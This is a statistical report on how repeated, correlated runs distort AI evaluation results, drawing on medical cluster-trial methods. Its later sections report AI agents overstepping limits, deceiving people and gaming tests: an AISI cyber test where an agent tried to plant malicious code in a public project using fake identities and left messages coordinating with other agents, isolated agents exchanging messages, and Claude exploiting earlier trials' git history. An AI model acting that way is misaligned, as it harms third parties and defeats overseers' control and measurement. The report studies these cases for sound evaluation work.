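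Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, found the same dependence in two other collections. One contained 19 models with planted quirks. A tool that reads a model's intermediate predictions recovered the quirk more often from models that had kept more of their general knowledge (correlation 0.76). Ten more models from one recipe would therefore share whatever makes that recipe's models easy or hard to audit.

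The success rates give only one of the two probabilities needed for a likelihood ratio. All 56 AuditBench models have a hidden behaviour, so the benchmark cannot show how often the agent would report one in a model that has none. That rate matters because one of the tools, which pushes models towards honesty, often made them report faults they did not have.

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and two benign ones. A human working with an auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither benign model. The saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they did, so the result is weak evidence about whether an audit would catch a model that had. Even for overt saboteurs, zero misses in three cases is compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a miss rate as high as 63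 percent. Zero false alarms in two cases is compatible, at the same confidence level, with a false-alarm rate as high as 78 percent. Auditing more models would lower these upper bounds, but repeating the audit on the same five would not.

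## Evidence from medical statistics on groups of unequal size

Medical statisticians often have to average over groups whose size is related to the outcome. In dental studies, for example, patients with few teeth tend to have less healthy teeth. Suppose one patient has 28 teeth, 7 of them diseased, and another has 4 teeth, 3 of them diseased. Then 10 of the 32 teeth are diseased, or 31 percent, but the average of the two patients' rates (25 and 75 percent) is 50 percent.

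Statisticians call such groups *clusters*. Seaman, Pavlou and Copas (2014), in *Methods for Observed-Cluster Inference When Cluster Size Is Informative*, give the usual definition of *informative cluster size*. Let N be the number of members in a group and Y the outcome of a member drawn at random from that group. The size is non-informative if, for every N,

expected value of Y given N = expected value of Y

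and informative otherwise. If the analysis includes explanatory variables such as age, both sides hold them fixed. The running example has informative cluster size if defective systems, which get more episodes, also produce bad transcripts more often.

Large hospitals may differ from small ones in their staff or patients, and hospitals that treat patients well may also be better at recruiting them for a trial. In toxicology, a pregnant animal especially sensitive to a chemical may lose more foetuses and have more birth defects among the surviving pups, so defects would be more common in smaller litters. *Sample Size Calculations for Partially Clustered Trials* gives further examples, including trials with twins and other multiple births, and re-randomisation designs, in which a patient can enter the same trial more than once.

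### Averaging over members or over groups

An *estimand* is the exact quantity an analysis is meant to estimate. When cluster size is informative, there are at least two possible estimands. The *member average* gives every member equal weight, like the 31 percent of teeth. The *group average* gives every group equal weight, like the 50 percent for the two patients. It is the expected outcome for a member picked at random from a randomly picked group. Neither average includes groups with no members.

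The choice matters most in cluster-randomised trials, which assign whole hospitals, schools or villages to a treatment. Kahan, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Estimands in cluster-randomized trials*, illustrate it with a fictional trial. Three groups of 10 people each have a treatment effect of 5, and three groups of 100 each have an effect of 1. The averages are

member average = (30 × 5 + 300 × 1) / 330 ≈ 1.4

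group average = (3 × 5 + 3 × 1) / 6 = 3

If the effect is a difference in means, the two averages can differ only if the effect varies with group size. If it is an odds ratio, they can also differ when only the underlying risk varies with group size. The usual result of an AI evaluation is a plain failure rate with no control group to subtract, so the averages differ whenever the rate is correlated with the number of runs.

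Kahan and colleagues choose between the two estimands, the member average and the group average, according to whom the result is about. In their example, hospitals adopt a programme to improve emergency abdominal surgery. They prefer the member average for deaths within 90 days, because the aim is to save patients. The group average may be more relevant for whether a senior surgeon was in the operating theatre, because that outcome reflects how far hospitals changed their practice.

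### Which method estimates which average

Hoffman, Sen and Weinberg proposed *within-cluster resampling* in 2001. The analyst draws one member at random from each group, analyses that dataset with ordinary methods for independent data, repeats the procedure many times, and averages the results. Every group supplies one member to each draw, so the method estimates the group average.

In 2003, Williamson and colleagues weighted each member by one over the size of its group, which in large samples gives practically the same estimate without the repeated draws. A patient with 28 teeth contributes 28 weights of 1/28, and a patient with 4 teeth contributes 4 weights of 1/4, so each patient has a total weight of one. Pavlou, Seaman and Copas (2013) explain in *An Examination of a Method for Marginal Inference* that the same equations without these weights estimate the member average.

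Both versions are called *independence estimating equations* because they compute the estimate as if all members were independent. They then use a standard error that allows for correlation within groups.

Drawing one member from each group cannot show how similar the members of a group are. In *Within-cluster resampling for multilevel models under informative cluster size*, Lee, Kim and Skinner (2019) instead draw a fixed number of members from each group and use them to fit models with variation at several levels.

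A *mixed-effects model*, which gives each group its own random deviation from the overall mean, may estimate neither average. Kahan, Blette and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying estimands in cluster-randomised trials*, give the weight of a group of n members in a linear model of this kind as

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

This weight is the effective number of runs from the earlier discussion of correlated runs. If every group has the same underlying effect, these weights make the estimate as precise as possible. At ρ = 0 each group has weight n, which gives the member average, and at ρ = 1 each has weight 1, which gives the group average. In between, the estimate is a mixture of the two that depends on how correlated the data are. In the fictional trial, ρ = 0.05 gives small groups a weight of 6.9 and large ones 16.8, so the estimate is about 2.2, while the member average is 1.4 and the group average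 is 3. A larger trial does not remove the discrepancy. Estimating equations that assume an *exchangeable* correlation, meaning the same correlation between any two members of a group, have the same problem.

*Review of methods for handling confounding by cluster and informative cluster size* (Seaman, Pavlou and Copas, 2014) reports that when cluster size is informative, a linear mixed model can still estimate the effect of an explanatory variable correctly, provided that the effect is the same in every group and the variable has the same distribution in groups of every size. Even then, the estimate of the intercept, or overall level, can still be wrong. A model might therefore compare two prompts correctly while getting the overall failure rate wrong.

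### Two real trials

Kahan, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Informative cluster size in cluster-randomised trials*, looked for the problem in TRIGGER, a trial of blood transfusion for patients with acute bleeding in the upper digestive tract. Each of the six hospitals had between 91 and 201 patients and followed either a liberal rule (transfuse when haemoglobin falls below 100 grams per litre) or a restrictive one (wait until it falls below 80). For 17 outcomes, the re-analysis compared estimates of both averages with those from a standard model, either a mixed model or exchangeable estimating equations.

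For most outcomes the estimates were similar, but for five of the 17 the two averages differed by more than 10 percent. The largest differences among the continuous and the yes-or-no outcomes were these, with 95 percent confidence intervals in brackets:

| Effect of the restrictive rule | Member average | Group average | Standard model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients' rating of their own health, difference in points | 4.15 (−3.37 to 11.66) | 2.84 (−7.37 to 13.04) | 3.23 (−6.70 to 13.16) |
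| Blood clots or blocked blood supply in hospital, odds ratio | 0.43 (0.07 to 2.48) | 0.33 (0.06 to 1.77) | 0.41 (0.07 to 2.36) |

All of these intervals are consistent with no effect, so changing the estimand would not change the conclusion about either outcome. The differences between the averages could also be due to chance. In simulations without informative cluster size, a difference as large as the one in health ratings occurred 19 percent of the time, and five or more outcomes had differences above 10 percent in 4.8 percent of simulations. Health ratings were also missing for 46 percent of patients, which could itself make outcomes appear to depend on hospital size.

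The group average was the lower number in all five cases, which Kahan and colleagues find somewhat reassuring. This pattern is weaker support than it seems, because a lower number means a smaller benefit for the two quality-of-life measures but a larger benefit for the three odds ratios, which are all below one. The five differences therefore do not show that restrictive transfusion works better or worse in smaller hospitals.

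In a second trial, RESTORE, the choice of average did affect whether the result was statistically significant. The trial compared a sedation protocol with usual care for 2,449 children on ventilators, in 31 groups of 12 to 272. Kahan and colleagues estimated the odds ratio for one possible side effect, noisy breathing from a narrowed airway after the breathing tube was removed. It was 1.65 (1.02 to 2.67) for the member average and 1.38 (0.87 to 2.19) for the group average. Only the member average was statistically significant, and exchangeable equations, which analysts often use to estimate it, gave a non-significant 1.57 (0.98 to 2.50). The odds ratio was 2.26 in groups with at least 100 children and 1.15 in smaller groups, but this difference was not significant (p = 0.21). The two trials show that the estimates can differ in practice, but they don't prove that group size was the reason.

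### What investigators should state in advance

An analyst who sees both averages before choosing one can pick the more welcome result. Kahan, Bretz and colleagues (2026), in *CRT-Estimands Framework*, extend the international guidance on clinical trials to trials that randomise groups. They ask investigators to describe five things for each outcome:

- the population, of groups as well as individuals;
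- the treatments under comparison;
- the outcome measure;
- how the estimand handles later events that affect the outcome's meaning or existence, such as a patient's death or a hospital abandoning the treatment;
- the summary measure, including how it weights individuals and groups and, where relevant, whether it is *marginal* or *cluster-specific*.

A marginal measure pools the outcomes under each treatment before comparing them, while a cluster-specific measure compares them within each group and then averages the results. Suppose a treatment raises the rate of an event from 50 to 90 percent in one hospital and from 10 to 50 percent in another of the same size. The odds ratio is 9 in each hospital, but the pooled rates of 30 and 70 percent give an odds ratio of 5.4. Both calculations weight the hospitals equally, so readers could not tell from the weights alone which number the investigators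 mean.

The framework came from a literature review, a three-round survey with 73 participants and a meeting of 22 people, including statisticians, clinicians, journal editors and a patient representative. Under it, investigators choose the estimand but are expected to state the assumptions their method needs to be unbiased, and to check how far the results depend on those assumptions. One worked example, adapted from TRIGGER, counts further bleeding until day 28, or until death if the patient dies sooner, and specifies a marginal odds ratio that weights every patient equally.

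### Four systems with unequal numbers of transcripts

The same calculation applies to an AI evaluation, with systems as groups and transcripts as members. Suppose a developer has tested four systems:

| System | Transcripts | Bad transcripts | Bad rate | Weight per transcript average | Weight per system average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 0% | 5% | 25% |
| B | 2 | 0 | 0% | 5% | 25% |
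| C | 2 | 0 | 0% | 5% | 25% |
| D | 34 | 17 | 50% | 85% | 25% |
| Average bad rate | | | | **42.5%** | **12.5%** |

If a reviewer draws one of the 40 transcripts at random, the probability that it is bad is 42.5 percent, which is the useful figure for planning the review of a similar pile. If the reviewer first picks a system at random and then one of its transcripts, the probability is 12.5 percent, which describes how often a typical system in this set misbehaved. Summed scoring weights an isolated evaluator's reports in the first way, and per-state averaging weights them in the second.

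Within-cluster resampling also gives 12.5 percent. Each draw contains three clean transcripts and one from system D, which is bad half the time, so the bad rate in a draw is 0 or 25 percent. A mixed model's weights would give an average of about 30 percent at ρ = 0.1 and 16 percent at ρ = 0.5.

Neither average is the probability that a system has a defect. One system in four produced any bad transcripts, but 25 percent is also a poor estimate of the share with a defect, because two transcripts are a weak test. A system that fails half the time still produces two clean transcripts in a quarter of cases. In a hospital trial, a patient's death or recovery matters in itself, whereas an evaluator who wants to know about a hidden state uses a transcript mainly as evidence. An average that weights every system equally can still rest on more evidence about some systems than others.

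Four systems are also far too few for a reliable average. The 12.5 percent average has a standard error of 12.5 percentage points, computed from the four rates. Kahan and colleagues warn that these methods typically need many groups for valid standard errors.

The analogy with patients is weaker still when the tester chooses the size of each group. The treatment affects every patient in a hospital, so the member average describes a real population. The 34 transcripts of system D may exist only because the developer ordered them. With 340 transcripts and the same bad rate, the average per transcript would rise to 49 percent, although no system had changed. The analogy is stronger if the transcripts are a random sample of real use, because each then records a session that affected a user.

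Seaman and colleagues distinguish data that someone could have collected from data that cannot exist, such as the health of a lost tooth. The 32 sessions of system A that the developer did not run are data that could have been collected. Inverse-size weighting also estimates the average over the complete groups if every group has at least one observed member and, for a given number of observed members, every selection of that size is equally likely.

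A common way of ordering follow-up tests violates this condition. Suppose every system has the same true failure rate of 20 percent and its runs are independent. The developer runs each system twice, and orders 32 more runs if either of the two is bad. Then 64 percent of systems stop after two clean transcripts, and the other 36 percent average about 22 percent bad transcripts. The expected average of the systems' rates is therefore only 0.36 × 22 percent, or about 8 percent. Pooling all transcripts over many systems would give the correct 20 percent, but only because the systems here all have the same failure rate. If their rates differ, the follow-up runs give too much weight to the worst systems. Averaging only the first two transcripts of every system gives the right group average whether or not the rates differ, because the developer ran those two regardless of the results.

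## Experiments that measure what a repeated run adds

A second run of the same model on the same task may add almost no information, whereas a second patient in the same hospital usually adds some information about a treatment because the two patients are different people. Since 2024, several research teams have measured how much a second run adds by giving models the same tasks repeatedly. Current practice largely goes back to Miller (2024), who in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* borrowed a correction for grouped data from the social sciences.

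### Standard errors for grouped results

Miller treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger population, so the score estimates what NIST calls generalized accuracy. For n independent results, the standard error of the score is their standard deviation divided by √n. If the results come in groups, Miller adds a term for pairs from the same group:

(clustered standard error)² = (ordinary standard error)² + (1/n²) × sum of (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄)

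s_i and s_j are two results from the same group, and s̄ is the mean of all n results. The sum covers every such pair, in both orders. The products roughly cancel out if results in a group are unrelated, but if they tend to fall on the same side of the mean, most products are positive and the standard error grows.

Suppose a model attempts four problems five times each, and always solves two of them and always fails the other two. The twenty results have a mean of 0.5 and an ordinary standard error of about 0.11. To account for clustering, we multiply the deviations from the mean for each ordered pair of different attempts at the same problem. There are 80 such pairs, each with a product of 0.25, so they add 80 × 0.25/400 = 0.05 to the squared standard error. The clustered standard error is about 0.25, the same as for four independent results.

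Miller compared clustered and unclustered standard errors on three benchmarks, using Anthropic models. The clustered error was 3.05 times as large on DROP, which asks many questions about each passage of text. It was 1.88 times as large on MGSM, which repeats each maths problem in ten languages, and 1.10 times as large on RACE-H, another reading test. Each cluster contains different questions, not repeated runs of one question. The MGSM ratio implies a correlation of about (1.88² − 1)/9, or 0.28, between versions of a problem in different languages.

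Errors of this size may be common. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Messing found that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60 percent too small. A standard error half its proper size corresponds to a design effect of four.

Miller gives the usual advice for repeated runs, which is to average the answers to each question first. The gain from extra answers depends on how much results vary within a question. If the model's success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions, the variance between questions is 1/12 and the average variance within a question is 1/6. Taking K answers per question instead of one then multiplies the variance of the score by (1 + 2/K)/3. Two answers remove a third of the variance, four remove half, and no number can remove more than two thirds.

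### Sixteen models on 99 programming problems

Zhou and colleagues found much less to gain on real programming problems. In March 2026 they gave the 100 most recent public problems on LeetCode, a practice site for programmers, to 16 models from five providers. Each model attempted each problem five times with each of two prompts, and LeetCode's judge marked every program as passing or failing. One model returned no response to one problem under one prompt, so they dropped that problem for all models, which left 99 problems and 15,840 runs.

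They split the variance of a model's score into two parts. Let B be the variance between problems in the model's chance of success, and W the average variance between runs of the same problem. With N problems and R runs of each,

variance of the score = (B + W/R) / N

More runs shrink only the second part, while more problems shrink both. The intraclass correlation, B/(B + W), had a median of 0.744 and ranged from 0.59 to 0.95. These figures are for the more detailed prompt and exclude two models whose settings differed from the rest.

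Unlimited repetition would still leave a variance of B/N, so it can reduce the variance from a single run per problem by a factor of at most 1 + W/B, which equals 1/ρ. This limit had a median of 1.34 and ranged from 1.05 to 1.71. The width of a confidence interval depends on the square root of the variance, so repetition can narrow the interval by at most 14 percent for the median model and 23 percent for the most variable one. Five runs already achieve a factor of about 1.25 at the median. In Miller's evenly spread example, the limit would be 3. It is lower on LeetCode because the models either passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80 percent of the problems.

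The same split explains why an interval that pools all the runs is wrong in both directions. A single pass-or-fail result has a variance of B + W, and the pooled formula divides all of it by the total number of runs. For GPT-4.1, which passed 59.6 percent of its runs, the 95 percent intervals compare as follows:

| Interval | Variance | Width in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| All runs pooled | (B + W) / NR | 8.6 |
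| For new problems of the same kind | (B + W/R) / N | 18.2 |
| For these 99 problems only | W / NR | 4.1 |

For new problems, the pooled formula divides B by R, although reruns do not reduce B. At the median correlation, this makes the interval too narrow by a factor of √(1 + 4ρ), or 1.99. For the fixed set, B is not a source of uncertainty, so including it makes the interval too wide by a factor of 1/√(1 − ρ), or 1.98. The measured median factors were 2.05 and 1.96, respectively.

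In simulations based on three of the models, pooled 95 percent intervals contained the average for the wider population of problems only 60 to 72 percent of the time. When the intervals treated each problem's runs as a group, 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs on the leaderboard were statistically indistinguishable.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that error bars based on the central limit theorem, such as Miller's, are unreliable with fewer than a few hundred data points. The LeetCode set is that small. But in simulations by Zhou and colleagues, clustered intervals of this type for new problems had 93 to 95 percent coverage, so the error at 99 problems was slight.

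The best number of runs per problem also depends on cost. If adding a problem costs c_p and each run costs c_g, then N problems with R runs each cost N(c_p + R c_g). Minimising the variance for a fixed budget gives

best R = √[(W/B) × (c_p/c_g)]

If new problems were free, one run of each would be best. With W/B at 0.28, the ratio of the median components, repeating runs becomes worthwhile once a new problem costs more than about 3.5 times as much as a run, and five runs per problem are best when it costs about 88 times as much. The exact number of runs matters little. If a problem costs about 880 times as much as a run, the best number is about 16, but using five widens the interval by only 1.3 percent.

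Zhou and colleagues ran most models at a temperature of 0.3, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. They warn that their figures may not hold at the higher temperatures common elsewhere. They also expect a higher ceiling on benchmarks with more problems of medium difficulty.

### Agents on longer tasks

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured run-to-run variation in agents that work through many steps. They used SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which an agent has to resolve a reported issue in a real software project and automated tests check its work. They ran three open-weight models, each with two agent programs and two temperature settings. Each of the 12 combinations attempted every task ten times, producing 60,000 transcripts in total.

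Within each configuration, the highest of the ten scores was 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points above the lowest, and the standard deviation was 0.7 to 1.8 points. If the standard deviation is 1.5 points, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 2.1 points. A new agent that scores two or three points higher in one run may therefore be no better than the old one.

Scores still varied between runs with the temperature set to zero, which in theory makes a model deterministic. The standard deviations were 1.0 to 1.8 points, partly because rounding errors in the computation depend on the hardware and on which other requests run at the same time. In one pair of runs at temperature zero, the model's first 93 tokens were identical. The wording of its reasoning then diverged slightly, and the two runs searched different parts of the code. One run put its change in the wrong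 place and failed, while the other succeeded.

Lowering the temperature can also change the ability the test is meant to measure. With one of the agent programs, it reduced the score of the model DeepSWE-preview from 31.4 to 20.4 percent. Miller had warned against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, partly because this can turn variation between runs into variation between questions, which repetition cannot reduce. In one of Miller's examples, it triples the variance that remains no matter how many times each question is repeated.

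Bjarnason and colleagues advise evaluators to run every task several times and to work out beforehand how many runs they need. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, each agent needs about 9 runs for an 80 percent chance of detecting a two-point improvement at the 5 percent significance level. Detecting a one-point improvement under the same conditions takes 36 runs. They also recommend reporting how often at least one of several attempts succeeds and how often all of them do.

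All the runs used the same 500 tasks, so these numbers measure performance on those tasks only. They can still be used to make a rough estimate for new tasks. With the other agent program and a temperature of 1.0, DeepSWE-preview averaged 34.4 percent with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. W is therefore about 500 × 0.015², or 0.11, which is half of the total variance of 0.344 × 0.656 = 0.226. This makes the correlation about 0.5 and the ceiling about 2. Averaging ten runs instead of using one would cut the standard error from 1.5 points to 0.5 for the same 500 tasks, but only from 2.1 to 1.6 for new tasks. A standard deviation from ten runs is imprecise, but the estimate suggests that repetition helps more here than on LeetCode.

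### Graders that repeat their mistakes

Evaluators often run an AI grader several times on the same transcript and take the majority verdict. Zhang and Martinez tested how much this helps, using seven open-weight models of 1 to 32 billion parameters. Each model judged 250 answers ten times under each of three prompts, for 52,500 judgements. Humans labelled which answers matched the reference.

On VerifyBench, the easier of the two sets of answers, the correlation between a grader's repeated ratings of the same answer was between 0.50 and 0.93. Ten ratings therefore gave only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. Under the standard prompt, doubling the ratings to twenty would raise the equivalent number for the least correlated grader from 1.81 to 1.89. Larger graders' ratings were not noticeably less correlated than those of small graders.

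Averaging removes only the errors that change from run to run. Suppose a grader misreads an unusual notation and accepts a particular wrong answer 90 percent of the time. A thousand runs would measure that rate very precisely, but the majority verdict would almost certainly be wrong. The smallest model in the study accepted 79 percent of wrong VerifyBench answers under the standard prompt, so a majority vote over its ratings would accept most of them too.

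A simulation in the same study shows how the benefit disappears. The simulated grader accepts 90 percent of correct answers and 15 percent of incorrect ones.

| Correlation between ratings | Accuracy of one rating | Accuracy of a majority of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86.3% | 99.6% |
| 0.5 | 86.4% | 88.5% |
| 0.9 | 86.5% | 86.5% |

One acceptance from this grader multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by 0.90/0.15, or 6. Under the beta-binomial model with a correlation of 0.9, ten acceptances multiply those odds by only about 7.5.

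Consistent errors also make a grader look more accurate than it is. Zhang and Martinez fitted a standard statistical model that estimates a grader's error rates from its ratings alone and assumes the ratings are independent given the truth. The model underestimated the sum of the two error rates in all 42 combinations of grader, prompt and answer set, by a median of 0.31. Its 95 percent intervals for the rate of accepting wrong answers never contained the true value.

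A version that allows for correlation did much better, and about 90 percent of its intervals contained the true value on VerifyBench. In general, it needs at least five ratings per answer, and without human labels it cannot work for a grader that accepts wrong answers at least as often as right ones. For graders that accepted right answers more often than wrong ones, human labels for a tenth of the answers cut the average error in the estimated share of correct answers from 0.12 to 0.03. This gain is somewhat overstated because Zhang and Martinez chose the labelled answers to match the true proportions. The labels did not improve the verdicts on individual answers.

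### Repeated runs in a significance test

When two models answer the same questions, comparing them question by question removes much of the noise caused by differences in question difficulty. *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to test whether a more efficient version of a model, such as one that stores its numbers less precisely, has lost accuracy. The test uses only the questions that one version gets right and the other gets wrong.

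Let b be the number of questions that only the original gets right, and c the number that only the cheaper version gets right. If the two are equally accurate, each disagreement is like a fair coin toss. The p-value is then the probability of at least b heads in b + c tosses. This is an exact, one-sided form of McNemar's 1947 test. In one case, Kübler and colleagues detected a loss of 0.79 percentage points with a p-value of about 0.00002. Treating the two scores as independent would have made the loss much harder to detect.

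The coin-toss argument holds only if each question counts once. Suppose b is 12 and c is 8, which gives a p-value of 0.25. If an analyst runs both versions ten times, gets the same answers each time, and enters every run as a new question, the counts become 120 and 80 and the p-value falls to about 0.003. With a hundred copies, it is below 10⁻¹⁸. The copies contain no new information, but enough of them will make any chance imbalance between b and c look statistically significant.

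Real repeats usually differ a little, so they carry some information about how the two versions perform on these questions. If the versions differ at all on this set, a pooled p-value will approach zero as runs accumulate, which can validly show that they differ on these questions. To test whether the difference extends to new questions, the analyst can average each version's runs on each question, then test the per-question differences between those averages.

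In *Who Gets Named*, Żatuchin (2026) asked four models with web search 120 questions, such as who is the best estate agent in a given city, five times each, and recorded whether each response named an individual. Responses to the same question had a correlation of 0.258. With 20 responses per question, the design effect was 1 + 19 × 0.258 = 5.90, which reduced the effective number of responses from 2,400 to 407.

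Żatuchin asked nine questions both in English and in the local language. The models named someone in 36.7 percent of responses to the English version and 15.6 percent of responses to the local-language version. If all 360 responses were independent, the p-value for this difference would be about 0.000005. Żatuchin reports a p-value of 0.074 after correcting for the grouping of responses.

Each group of 20 responses mixes four models, whose rates of naming someone ranged from 9 to 38 percent. The correlation of 0.258 therefore does not show how similar five runs of a single model are. If the correlation stayed the same, doubling the number of runs would raise the effective number of responses only from 407 to about 434, while doubling the number of questions would raise it to about 814.

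Kotawala (2026) extended Miller's methods to leaderboards in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, which examined the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. For four of the nine pairs of neighbouring models in the ranking, the benchmark was too small to reliably detect a gap of the observed size. Allowing for correlation within subjects raised the number of such pairs to six.

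*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) generalised the formulas to any number of models. On 1,497 of the MMLU-Pro questions, 5 of the 15 pairs among six models differed significantly, but only 3 did after correction for multiple comparisons.

### Runs that share a task and runs that share a model

Most of these experiments group repeated runs by task. A hidden defect, however, belongs to the model, so all 495 LeetCode runs of a model under one prompt share it, whichever problem they come from. Dividing 495 by the design effect of about 4 gives roughly 124 effective runs for estimating the pass rate, but this is not the number of independent pieces of evidence about a defect.

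The grader study comes closer because it measures correlations among ratings of answers that are in the same true state. However, that state is a property of the answer rather than of the model under test.

To measure how redundant repeated runs are when testing for a hidden defect, an experimenter would need to run many models, some with the defect and some without, several times each on several tasks. Sheshadri and colleagues' audit of 56 models with planted behaviours comes close to this design, but all of them had a hidden behaviour.

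Among models in the same state, all tested on the same tasks, the variance of a model's average failure rate would have three parts:

M + I/T + W/(TR)

Here T is the number of tasks and R the number of runs per task. M is the variance between models in their overall failure rate, I is the variance from different tasks being hard for different models, and W is again the variance between runs. Suppose M is 0.01, I is 0.04 and W is 0.15. Ten runs of one task give a variance of 0.065, while one run of each of ten tasks gives 0.029. A thousand runs, ten on each of a hundred tasks, give about 0.011. More runs or tasks can't bring the variance below 0.01, because models with the same defect still differ in how often they fail.

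## How published AI evaluations have counted runs that were not independent

Two runs can be related even after an evaluator has accounted for their shared model and task, because they may also use the same computer, read the same files or reach the same websites. Anthropic's January 2026 guide to agent evaluations recommends starting every trial from a clean environment, because leftover files, cached data or exhausted memory can make several trials fail together for reasons unrelated to the agent.

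State left over from earlier trials can also raise a score. In some internal tests, Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage by reading the git history (the saved record of changes to the code) from earlier trials. The success rate across such trials is not a valid estimate of how often an agent succeeds from a fresh start, because in later trials the agent can use information from earlier ones.

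For an agent that succeeds 75 percent of the time, the guide gives the probability of three successes in three trials as 0.75³, or about 42 percent. This multiplication assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose instead that the agent always succeeds on a healthy machine and always fails on an overloaded one, and that 75 percent of machines are healthy. If all three trials run on the same machine, the probability that all succeed is 75 percent. The probability that at least one succeeds is also 75 percent, compared with 98 percent if the trials were independent.

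All the trials may also share a faulty test. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42 percent on CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce published research results. An Anthropic researcher then found that the grader rejected 96.12 because the expected answer was 96.124991…, that some instructions were ambiguous, and that random variation made some results impossible to reproduce exactly. The score rose to 95 percent after these faults were fixed and the model was run with a less restrictive agent program.

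### Computing resources on Terminal-Bench

Anthropic began its experiment with computing resources after finding that its scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 did not match the official leaderboard and that as many as 6 percent of tasks were failing because of infrastructure errors. Anthropic's system shut down a task's container, the isolated environment in which the agent works, as soon as it exceeded the recommended resources, while the leaderboard's system allowed it to exceed them briefly.

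These are the results for three of the six resource settings that Anthropic then compared:

| Resource limit | Infrastructure errors | Success rate compared with the strict limit |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended amount, strictly enforced | 5.8% | – |
| Three times the recommended amount | 2.1% | no significant difference (p = 0.40) |
| No limit | 0.5% | 6 percentage points higher (p < 0.01) |

Most of the runs that crashed under the strict limit would have failed anyway, so preventing crashes barely improved the score. When resources increased beyond three times the recommended amount, the success rate rose by almost 4 points while errors fell by only 1.6, so the extra resources were helping agents solve tasks.

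In one task, which involves fitting a statistical model, some AI models start by installing a large collection of Python packages, and under a tight memory limit they run out of memory before writing any code. Others write the mathematical code themselves and need far less memory. The limit therefore favours the second approach, and could change the models' ranking as well as their scores.

Anthropic also tested 227 problems from SWE-bench, a set of software repair tasks, with ten runs of each. Scores were 1.54 points higher with five times the baseline memory, and more runs at the baseline alone could not have revealed this difference.

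According to Anthropic, simple confidence intervals on such benchmarks already span 1 to 2 points, and the effect of resources adds to that. It advises scepticism about leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the test set-ups are documented and matched, and recommends running tests at several times and on several days. The effect of resources had the same direction across different Anthropic models but varied in size. Anthropic has not rigorously tested other developers' models.

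### Runs that can reach one another

Runs that each start on a fresh computer are still not independent if they can communicate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate exchanged messages during a test in July 2026. Their results therefore can't be counted as separate trials.

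Later that month, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found a link between runs in its own cyber tests. AISI's *Incident Report* describes an agent that left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. Later agents found and used accounts and other material it had left online. AISI had isolated the agents from its other systems but had deliberately given them internet access.

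This link also affects how to read AISI's main result. AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to persuade its maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

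Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the actions. The other two came from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so the 17 must have come from nine runs. The rate depends heavily on what one counts:

| What is counted | Count | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with an unsanctioned action, all models | 10 of 122 | 8.2% |
| Same, Mythos 5 only | 9 of 43 | 20.9% |
| Same, GPT-5.6 Sol only | 1 of 35 | 2.9% |
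| Same, the other five models | 0 of 44 | 0% |
| Models with at least one such run | 2 of 7 | 29% |
| Actions per run, all models | 19 in 122 | 0.16 per run |

The last figure is an average number of actions, not a probability. Some runs contained several actions, so reading it as a 16 percent chance of misconduct in a run would nearly double the true share of 8.2 percent. AISI warns that the 19 cases were not separate incidents, since most belonged to one sustained line of activity by a Mythos 5 agent.

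Even the 8.2 percent depends on how many runs each model had. Mythos 5 had 35 percent of the runs, and if every model counted equally, the average rate would be 3.4 percent. With models as the groups, the 8.2 percent corresponds to the member average in the medical trials and the 3.4 percent to the group average. Neither is a good estimate of any particular model's rate. The five models with no recorded actions had about nine runs each on average, and a model with no recorded actions in nine runs could still have a rate as high as 28 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

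Nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs went wrong. If the runs were independent, the 95 percent confidence interval for the rate would be about 10 to 36 percent. But later agents used what an earlier one had left, so some of the nine may have gone wrong only because another had done so first. If all nine were effectively one event, they would show that the behaviour is possible but provide little evidence of how often it would start in a fresh environment.

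Some runs also shared an error in the instructions, which led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge without exceeding its intended scope. AISI does not think this fully explains the behaviour, because the agent behaved the same way in some runs where it had the information it needed. Separate rates for runs with and without the error would help show how much it contributed.

The behaviour also ended the testing, because an alert about unusual network traffic led AISI to stop all the runs within an hour. Any run cut short had less time to go wrong, and the total number of runs may depend on when the alert came. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other conditions.

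### Prompts and responses in the Claude 2 model card

A published rate can be hard to interpret even when the test is much simpler. Kaur discusses a result from Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2, in which the model's responses to four of 328 prompts were scored as more harmful than a fixed refusal. That is 1.2 percent of prompts, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.33 to 3.09 percent.

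But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in total. Kaur argues that a claim about deployment needs the share of responses that are harmful, because a user receives a response. The card does not give the number of harmful responses, and the number of flagged prompts cannot replace it.

If a prompt was flagged when at least one of its five responses was harmful, the four flagged prompts produced between 4 harmful responses (one each) and 20 (five each). The rate per response was therefore between 0.24 and 1.22 percent, and the more strongly responses to the same prompt are correlated, the closer it is to the upper figure.

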